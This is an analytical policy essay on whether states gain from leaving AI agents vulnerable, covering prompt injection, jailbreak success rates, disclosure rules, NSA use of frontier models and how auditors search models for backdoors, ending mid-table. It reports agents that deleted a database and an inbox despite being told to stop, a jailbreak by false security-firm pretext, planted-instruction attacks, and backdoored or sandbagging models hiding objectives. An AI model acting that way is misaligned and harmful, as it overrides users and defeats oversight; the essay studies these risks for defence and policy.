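The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats and flaws, and a senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle depended on the act. Federal agencies may use the information only to protect computers and data and for a few other listed purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack or prosecuting certain crimes. Espionage is not a listed purpose, so on an ordinary reading the NSA may not use a flaw that a company has reported under the act to spy on a foreign ministry.

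That protection has gaps. The law firm's guide advises companies to check whether the act fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle. Section 2(d) also tells the clearinghouse to find flaws itself. The act's limits apply to information that others share, so they may not cover those flaws. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Its limits still apply to information that companies shared before it expires, but later reports would need a renewal or some other protection, such as a contract.

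Enforcement would be harder still, because if the NSA exploited a flaw reported to Gold Eagle, it could say it had found the flaw independently. AI models now find so many flaws that the claim would often be true, and only the agency's classified records could show when it wasn't.

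## How flaws in AI agents differ from flaws in software

Disclosure works for ordinary software because a manufacturer that learns of a flaw can usually fix it. AI agents are harder to fix because nobody yet knows how to completely remove some of their most serious weaknesses, although developers can make them rarer.

### Five differences

A software bug can usually be traced to specific lines of code. Heartbleed, for example, came from a missing check on the length of a message, and programmers fixed it with a few lines of code. Agents also run on ordinary software that has such bugs. But the model at the centre of an agent learned its behaviour from data, so when it obeys a stranger's instructions there is rarely a faulty line to correct. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) made the same point about machine learning in general.

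Developers therefore have to retrain the model or build protections around it, and neither fixes a flaw as completely as a patch does. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to make image classifiers resist tiny alterations that make them misidentify a picture. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, yet the alterations still worked more than half the time. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more prompt injections even made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times.

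A software bug affects only products that contain the faulty code, so Heartbleed affected only products that used the faulty versions of OpenSSL. An attack developed on one AI model can also work on products from unrelated companies. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on small, freely available models and found that they often worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI and Google, though only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Conversely, Lohn and Hoffman note that companies often adapt a model to one user, and an attack on that user's version may fail on everyone else's. Defenders can look up which versions of a program contain a bug, but they may have to test each AI product separately.

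A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers can change it for all users at once, whereas an ordinary software fix protects only the users who install it, as WannaCry showed. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that a prompt injection could have extracted private data through its Copilot assistant. Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft had already changed the service. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep running old copies indefinitely.

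Central control also makes changes to a model harder for outsiders to detect. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users often cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, and that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it. A company could also weaken its agent without users noticing.

The last difference is secrecy. EternalBlue was valuable because Microsoft did not know about the flaw it exploited, whereas prompt injection has been publicly known by that name since 2022. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks it first among the risks of applications built on language models. Only a specific injection that works on a specific product can be secret.

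### Why prompt injection persists

Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases called SQL injection, in which someone types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains that this fix cannot be applied to a language model, which only predicts what comes next in a single stream of text.

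Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to give it less authority, or try to detect attacks before the model reads them. David C argues that developers using any of these methods are trying to impose a distinction between data and instructions that the technology lacks. Filters that block known attack phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

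David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises using ordinary software to limit the damage. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers should not have tools that its owner would refuse to give those strangers. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that task.

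The history of SQL injection is not encouraging. People first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches, even though a complete fix existed.

The leading developers have made similar admissions. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that no browser agent was immune to it, and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk.

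### Success rates against 2026 agents

Agents became much harder to hijack during 2026. The best public comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs agent-hijacking contests and turns the attacks into a benchmark. Each figure below is the average chance, across many scenarios, that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
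| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The Decoder took the Claude figures from Anthropic's documentation, and the GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two companies may have tested under different conditions, so the improvement within each company's results is more reliable than the gap between the two companies' results.

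OpenAI used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had collected by April 2026, five months before OpenAI released Astra. Nobody could have written them for Astra, so the 8.5% shows that old attacks sometimes work on a new model. Attackers who study a model can do better. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attackers who adapted to them beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

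A state can also afford more than 15 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts implies a chance of about 0.6% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. For Opus 5, the chance would be 49%. This calculation is crude, because some scenarios are easy to attack successfully and others may be impossible. Failed attempts also warn defenders who keep good logs.

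Browser agents have improved even more. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* gives that figure for Opus 4.8, while The Decoder reports that no attack on an Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days, all through the same flaw. One of their targets was Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

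An AI agent's security also depends on protections outside the model. VentureBeat reports that Meta's separate defences cut the attack success rate on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. A customer who downloads a model and runs it without such defences gets much less protection.

Customers who use a cheaper model may be less protected against prompt injections. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside material. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍 reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the score was 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users received in October, and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the free version. If the tests were the same, attacks on Luna succeeded 20 times as often as attacks on Astra.

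Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks AI developers have made these attacks much harder by training their models to resist them. Willison (2026) still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker.

Jailbreaks persist as well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

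### Withholding an exploit or neglecting the weakness

A state can hide a particular prompt injection from the product's maker, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, or it can neglect the general problem of prompt injection. Investigators would need different evidence for each.

To prove that an agency withheld a flaw, someone would have to show that it had a working attack on a named product and did not tell the company. Leaked tools, traces on a victim's system, or the agency's own records could show this. But if the company replaces the model, the attack may stop working, and nobody outside the company can then confirm that it ever worked.

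Neglect produces no secret tool that someone could leak, so investigators would have to compare budgets, purchasing rules and official advice with what the government did about similar risks. To learn why the government failed to act, they would probably also need internal documents or testimony.

Britain shows why the two accusations need to be treated separately. GCHQ could use vulnerable agents to spy on foreign targets, yet its National Cyber Security Centre has publicly warned organisations not to rely on products that promise to stop prompt injection. The warning is evidence against neglect, but it doesn't show whether GCHQ also keeps particular injections secret.

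An agency caught withholding an exploit could also argue that everyone already knew agents were vulnerable, so reporting one more injection would have made no difference. That might be true of a minor variation on a known attack. But it would be a poor excuse for withholding a reliable attack on a widely used product, because the maker could at least have trained the model against it or restricted the agent's tools.

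### Which reports AI companies accept

An agency that does want to report a weakness needs somewhere to send it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how 264 AI companies handle such reports. The companies came from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and included makers of models, applications and data tools.

Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned AI problems and only 8% had no channel. Among data science platforms, 68% had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

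The companies that mentioned AI did not all want the same reports:

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. Companies readily accept a report that an outsider can reach someone else's data, because that is a security breach however the attacker achieves it. They are less interested in reports that a user can get a model to break its rules. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks might be impossible. Other companies objected that they could not reliably reproduce such problems or fix them directly.

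Piao and colleagues found that some companies exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary rewards but accept them through another channel, so an exclusion does not always mean that a company ignores the problem. Google, for example, has a separate programme for abuse. The policies they studied date from August 2025 or earlier, and companies were changing them often.

These exclusions make it easier for an agency to excuse keeping a jailbreak secret, because the agency could truthfully say that the company's main reporting programme would have rejected a report of it.

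### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Software companies and researchers already have a standard procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a vulnerability tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing the details. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each vulnerability its own number so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

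Cattell and colleagues argue that this procedure does not suit AI models, partly because people expect models to make mistakes. One email missed by a spam filter needs no special report, but an easy, repeatable way past the filter does. Someone reporting a flaw therefore has to show a pattern that meets a statistical standard. They also consider the CVE definition of a vulnerability too narrow, because it requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, which leaves out problems such as bias against a group of people.

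They propose "coordinated flaw disclosure" instead, and define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer would set out the model's purpose and limits in a model card, a standard document describing it. Anyone who found behaviour outside those limits would report it with evidence. Adjudicators would then decide whether the flaw was real, balancing the interests of the company and the public. Accepted flaws would be listed in a catalogue modelled on CVE.

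Suppose a developer states that its agent ignores instructions in incoming email, and a researcher shows that it obeys them in 3% of cases. Under this scheme, the researcher would have a valid flaw to report, even if the developer had no complete fix. The developer could avoid such reports by promising less. If it warned in the model card that the agent sometimes follows such instructions, the same behaviour would arguably fall within the stated limits.

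Cattell and colleagues also acknowledge that a report can look damning when it only shows the normal error rate, and that a company can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2024, nearly 500 hackers tried out a related process on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They received payments when they showed that the model's documentation needed correcting. The developer's own staff judged the reports, so the trial did not test independent adjudication.

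Coordinated flaw disclosure would weaken an intelligence agency's excuse that reporting a flaw is pointless if nobody can fix it, though it would not require the agency to report anything. Lohn and Hoffman also want disclosures to reach users and their security teams, who can restrict an agent's access even if the vendor cannot repair the model.

### Whether the US equities charter covers AI flaws

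The US equities charter is older than AI agents of this kind. No public official guidance settles how it applies to them, so any answer is an interpretation of its definitions.

The charter requires that a flaw not be publicly known. It treats a flaw as publicly known if the vendor is aware of it or information about it is in the public domain.

A jailbreak fits these definitions worst. The user typically gets forbidden help from the model without breaking into anyone's system, and an agency could call that the misuse of a feature that works as designed, which the charter excludes. But the training that makes a model refuse is arguably a security measure, and a jailbreak defeats it. This argument is stronger for models that can carry out cyberattacks, because a jailbreak may be all a criminal needs to turn one into a powerful weapon.

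A prompt injection that steals files from a named product fits much better, since it does the same damage as a conventional exploit. Whether the process applies depends on what counts as the flaw. If it is the particular injection, the vendor may not know about it and the agency should submit it. If it is the model's general inability to separate instructions from data, everyone knows about it and the process does not apply. The first reading is more sensible, because programmers have known about whole classes of software bugs for decades and nobody thinks this exempts each new example from review. Microsoft also treated a specific prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own right when it gave the Copilot flaw a CVE number.

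The charter would most clearly cover a backdoor that a third party had planted in a model's weights without the developer's knowledge, since that is a hidden weakness in a product. The wording is harder to apply if the developer planted the backdoor. Read literally, it would count the weakness as publicly known because the developer knew of it, even if no customer did. Telling the developer would also be pointless, so the agency would have to warn users instead. If the agency had planted the backdoor itself, it could argue that it had never "discovered" anything.

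In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto recommend that federal cybersecurity policy expressly address vulnerabilities in AI systems. A few sentences in the charter would be enough to make clear that a specific injection is reviewable even though the general weakness is public, and that a backdoor does not count as public just because a vendor privately knows about it.

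Britain's disclosure process has a wider gap. Lohn and Hoffman report that the UK does not disclose flaws in "vulnerable-by-design" software because it sees "no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability" in it. If GCHQ accepts its own cyber security centre's view that language models are inherently confusable, it could exempt almost any prompt injection from disclosure.

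## Whether states gain from leaving AI agents weak

Under both the American and the British equities process, an agency could find grounds for keeping a prompt injection secret. It would have reason to do so only if it expected to gain. The argument that it would gain has four steps:

1. AI agents hold access to email, files and credentials such as passwords.
2. Intelligence services want that kind of access to other people's systems.
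3. A hijacked agent looks much like one that has made an ordinary error, so the victim may never suspect an attack.
4. A service may therefore prefer that developers fix weaknesses in agents slowly.

Steps 1 to 3 describe an opportunity, while step 4 is a claim about motive. A service could see the opportunity and still decide that its own country has more to lose.

### What a hijacked agent offers a spy

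An agent cannot answer its owner's email or update a company's records without access to them, so step 1 holds for most agents that do useful work.

Step 2 is hardly controversial. *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit* (Matishak, 2026) describes how the agency's Tailored Access Operations unit breaks into foreign computers and often leaves behind software that collects data for months or years. A hijacked agent could do some of this work without any added software, because its owner has already given it access. But the NSA worked for decades without hijacking AI agents, so weak agents would only add to the many ways it can already break in.

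Step 3 is only partly true. Agents do make alarming mistakes on their own. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes two cases, neither involving an attacker. In July 2025, an agent from the start-up Replit deleted a live database although the user had explicitly told it not to. Later, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, began deleting her entire inbox and kept going when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down. A saboteur who hijacked an agent to destroy files could pass the damage off as a mistake of this kind.

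Hijacking an AI agent is less deniable when used for espionage, which is most of what intelligence services do, than when used for sabotage. Agents rarely send a ministry's files to an unfamiliar server by accident, and the hidden instruction may still be in the logs.

### When silence pays

A service that reports a flaw gives up the access it provides. Let V be the value of that access, L the loss to the service's own country if others use the flaw, and p the chance that they find it. Keeping the flaw secret pays if

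V > pL

Suppose V is 10 and L is 100, in arbitrary units because only their ratio matters. Keeping the flaw secret is then worthwhile as long as p is below 10%. At the lowest published rate of rediscovery for ordinary software, 5.7% a year, p is 5.7% after one year and 11.1% after two. It passes 10% after about 21 months, so a service with these numbers should report the flaw within two years. Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for flaws in AI agents.

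The answer depends heavily on whether the 10 is a total or a yearly value. In the example, it is the total value of the access, however long the service keeps it. If the access were worth 10 every year, the service would gain 10 a year and risk an average yearly loss of 5.7, so it would never have a reason to report the flaw. Few flaws in agents are likely to last for years, because developers often replace their models, and this favours using a flaw quickly.

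How long a service keeps a flaw secret also depends on whose losses it counts. The service gets the intelligence, while hospitals, companies and other departments suffer most of the damage. A service that counted only a fifth of the loss would act as if L were 20. Its threshold would then be 50%, which it would take almost 12 years to reach. An intelligence service can therefore benefit from secrecy even when the state is harmed, which is a good reason to give other departments a vote in an equities process.

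The calculation is different for prompt injection in general, which is already widely known. That makes p effectively 1, so the state gains from leaving it unfixed only if V is greater than L. With the numbers above, the state would lose ten times what it gained.

A state could improve those odds by giving its own agencies' agents extra defences and leaving foreigners with the standard product. American export rules did something similar with encryption in the 1990s. The argument that states have an incentive to leave agents weak is therefore more convincing when the weaknesses mostly affect other countries than when they affect everyone.

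### How dependence raises the loss

The more a country relies on the same agents as its targets, the more it loses when someone else finds the flaw. The table shows how long a service could stay silent about the flaw as L grows, with V fixed at 10. The last column uses the 12.7% rediscovery rate from Herr and colleagues' study as if it were a yearly rate.

| Loss if others use the flaw (L) | Highest p at which silence pays | Time to reach it at 5.7% a year | Time at 12.7% a year |
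|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 11.8 years | 5.1 years |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 years | 9 months |
| 300 | 3.3% | 7 months | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2 months | 4 weeks |

The US government is deliberately increasing its dependence on AI. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

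Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April that within a couple of years AI co-workers in the agency's analytic platforms would "help draft key judgments" (Graves, 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*). Intelligence analysts read documents written by hostile governments, so an adversary could try to plant instructions in documents that such an agent would read. If the agent followed them, the adversary might influence what the president reads.

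States that use agents for defence are exposed in the same way. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI by having them check unfamiliar code for security problems, a use their makers advertise. Instructions hidden in the code led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. The institute advises against using AI agents for national security at all. A single demonstration cannot support such a broad conclusion, particularly now that newer models resist hidden instructions much better, but it shows how a defender's own agent could give an attacker access.

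V can also rise, because foreign governments and companies are adopting agents. If V and L both double, the threshold stays the same. For American products, L has probably grown faster than V with respect to China, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services there. A flaw in one of their agents therefore exposes far more American officials than Chinese ones. The opposite may be true of a Chinese model that few Americans use.

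### The NSA's use of Mythos

*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, April 2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of zero-days. Anthropic had given the model to only about 40 organisations, most of which were using it to scan their own systems. It was unclear how the NSA was using it.

By May the NSA had also tried Mythos on Microsoft software. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, relays a Bloomberg report that the model's speed had impressed the agency. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say what flaws the model had found, or whether the NSA already knew of them.

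The *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported in June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) adds that two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Summaries of the story differ on how far the work had gone. Semafor wrote that the NSA was apparently using the model for offensive purposes, while TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* said the agency was exploring such use and that it was unclear whether Mythos had a part in live operations.

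The NSA's access was not guaranteed, either. Later that month, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5, a later model.

A government can use AI to break into software without wanting AI itself to be easy to break into. If the NSA sends an AI agent into an enemy's network, the agent must follow the NSA's instructions and ignore any that the enemy has left there. The reports about Mythos support step 2, that intelligence services want access, but not step 4. If anything, they count against step 4, because an agency that hacks with AI agents is worse off when those agents are easy to hijack.

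### Attacks on AI systems

Military research on attacking AI comes closer to showing a motive, although much of the public work has a defensive purpose. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called SABER to build a team that tests American battlefield AI with what the agency calls counter-AI techniques. Methods that fool an American target-recognition system would probably help against a foreign one too, so an army that develops them has some reason to keep the best ones secret. But SABER concerns military systems, and armies gain little from weaknesses in the commercial agents their own soldiers use.

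State hackers have already benefited from a weakness in a commercial agent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers jailbroke it by persuading it that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. An intelligence service that depends on such a trick loses a capability when the developer trains the model to resist it.

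Those hackers used their own agent rather than hijacking a victim's. An attack in August 2025 came closer to the situation in the four-step argument. Unidentified attackers put malicious code into Nx, a popular set of programming tools, and the code prompted AI assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. Nobody has publicly tied that attack to a state.

### Early access to new models

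The US government also has a formal process for examining new models before most people can use them. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the order that created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, gave officials 60 days to set up this process.

First, officials must develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA director then consults the national cyber director, the head of CISA and others, and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The government can help choose those partners, which would get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

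Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that companies can come to feel they must join voluntary arrangements. It also notes that an intelligence agency has a role that could have gone to a civilian body such as NIST, and that because the criteria are secret, developers cannot comment on them or know in advance whether a model will meet them.

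The benchmark measures what a model can do to other systems. Section 3 does not tell the NSA to look for ways of hijacking the model itself, so the idea that early access could reveal such weaknesses is an inference, though a reasonable one. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more questions about their training data and the results of their red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Those results would include prompt injections and jailbreaks that still worked.

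The order leaves open whether the NSA could use such knowledge against the model's users. It requires "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure without specifying them. It also directs officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they could withhold some findings. A developer that wanted protection would have to negotiate terms that require the government to report any weakness it finds in the model and bar it from exploiting that weakness.

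The NSA wants the arrangement to cover as many models as possible. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. By December the practice seemed to go beyond the order's wording. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but mostly approved of it.

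### Pressure on AI companies

A government that wanted a developer to leave a weakness in place would need some leverage over the company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can apply.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026 under two laws. Congress wrote such laws mainly to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems.

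Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives for ideological reasons. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, and that the label was retaliation for its views and had cost it billions of dollars in business.

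Courts have split over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of the laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

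On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The ruling kept the limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including review by the full court.

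No one has reported that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to make Claude easier to hijack, so the case is evidence only of the government's leverage over the company. It also shows why such leverage is better suited to an open dispute than to a secret request. Anthropic refused, sued and told the public why, and a government that wanted a deniable weakness would need the company to stay quiet.

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The companies had been making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the talks with the administration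 began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

Several companies apparently agreed. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work, although VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for such research and might give the agency a first look at the results. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that another possible rule would limit the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

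These requests concern encryption, not flaws in agents, but they show that the NSA can quietly ask leading developers to slow security research, and that developers may comply. Seeing the research first would let the agency exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it, but the requests also had a defensive purpose, because officials feared that China would steal the work. The NSA also publicly urged organisations to adopt newer encryption and published instructions. An agency that cared only about reading other people's messages would have had no reason to give this advice, since following it makes organisations harder to spy on.

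### Official work to make agents safer

Weak agents harm the US government even if nobody attacks them, because officials who don't trust agents hold back from using them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, says that security concerns "hinder adoption today" in federal agencies, Mahmood reports. The government wants agents to process paperwork, run scientific research and support soldiers. The harm from slower adoption adds to pL, which makes neglect even less attractive.

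Governments have responded partly by issuing security advice. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 and the following year published guidance with allied agencies on running AI systems securely. In 2026 it co-signed guidance on AI agents, which advises organisations to limit what an agent can access. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs the centre and several departments to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information and jointly testing systems.

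An intelligence agency's security advice is fairly weak evidence of what it wants. Advice is easy to give, and the NSA, which strengthened the DES cipher, also by most accounts planted a backdoor in the Dual EC random number generator. Its defensive staff could sincerely want safer AI agents while its hackers kept a few prompt injections secret for their own use.

Publishing an attack is stronger evidence that a government wants secure agents, because it destroys the attack's value as a secret. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, described its attempts to hijack an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Existing attacks had worked 11% of the time, and the strongest of its new ones worked 81% of the time. The institute used the result to argue for harder tests, whereas a government that preferred weak agents could have kept it secret. CAISI has since begun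 work on security standards for agents.

US spending on backdoor detection is also hard to reconcile with a wish to leave AI exploitable. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has funded research on finding backdoors in AI models since 2019 through a programme called TrojAI. NIST runs the programme's public tests, so anyone can learn from them, including people looking for a backdoor that an American agency might have planted. Graves notes that IARPA has also funded interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

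The Pentagon fears planted weaknesses in the AI it uses. Mahmood reports that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, has named insiders at AI companies and poisoned models as concerns. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for its AI and to impose requirements on contractors. But Mahmood points out that the act sets no timetable for the standards, and that they would apply only to companies that serve the Pentagon. The uneven security described earlier is therefore still possible, with well-protected agents for soldiers and weaker ones for everyone else.

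### The missing evidence for deliberate delay

Three facts are documented: intelligence services want access to foreign systems, state hackers have exploited a weakness in a commercial agent, and the same governments pay for work to make agents safer. The claim that an intelligence service welcomes slow fixes is an inference. It is plausible for a service that counts only its own gains and losses, but much less plausible for a whole government that uses the same agents in its ministries and army.

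There is no public evidence that a government has delayed a fix for an AI agent, asked a developer to leave a weakness in one, or cut spending on defences because its spies benefited. Such evidence does exist for ordinary products in the NSA's 2013 budget request, which described a project to covertly make commercial designs exploitable.

The lack of a similar document for AI is only mildly reassuring. The public learned of that project from a leak about seven years after NIST standardised Dual EC, and AI agents came into wide use only around 2025, so a programme to weaken them could easily still be secret.

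## How auditors search a model for a planted weakness

An auditor is a person or organisation outside the development team that examines an AI model for hidden behaviour or weaknesses. If a state planted a weakness in a model, an auditor might find it this way, even without a leak.

The methods auditors can use depend on their access to the model. Anyone with an account can send prompts to a hosted model and read its answers. An auditor who has the weights can also run the model on their own computers and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer. Some methods also need a trusted model for comparison or the audited model's training data.

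| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing from outside | Permission to send prompts | Examples of suspicious answers | Behaviour that no test prompt sets off |
| Reconstructing triggers | Weights | A ranked list of possible triggers | Triggers that are not short, fixed phrases |
| Reading internal activity | Weights and example prompts | Signs of hidden behaviour on a given prompt | Behaviour that stays dormant on every prompt the auditor tries |
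| Comparing models | Weights of the suspect model and a trusted one | Prompts on which the two models differ | Backdoors that the trusted model also has |
| Inspecting training data | The data | Suspicious training examples | Poisoned examples that look ordinary |

### Testing behaviour from outside

The simplest audit is to send a model many prompts and look for odd answers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor that this audit can miss. A small model answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and corrects users who suggest the wrong city. If a certain phrase comes before the question, the model agrees with the user instead. The backdoor works almost every time, yet the model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it did before the backdoor was added.

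Suppose a trigger occurs in one random prompt in a billion. The chance that at least one of *n* random prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^n

If one random prompt in a billion contains the trigger, an auditor who tries a million prompts has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about three billion prompts, and would then have to recognise one strange answer as more than an ordinary mistake. A saboteur who knows the trigger can supply it on the first try.

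Auditors therefore look for particular kinds of behaviour instead of testing at random. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit of a model they had trained to have a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model pursues high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another exercise in 2025, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

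Such exercises take up experts' time, and the same people can't repeat one after they learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, scepticism about AI regulation, or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

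| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
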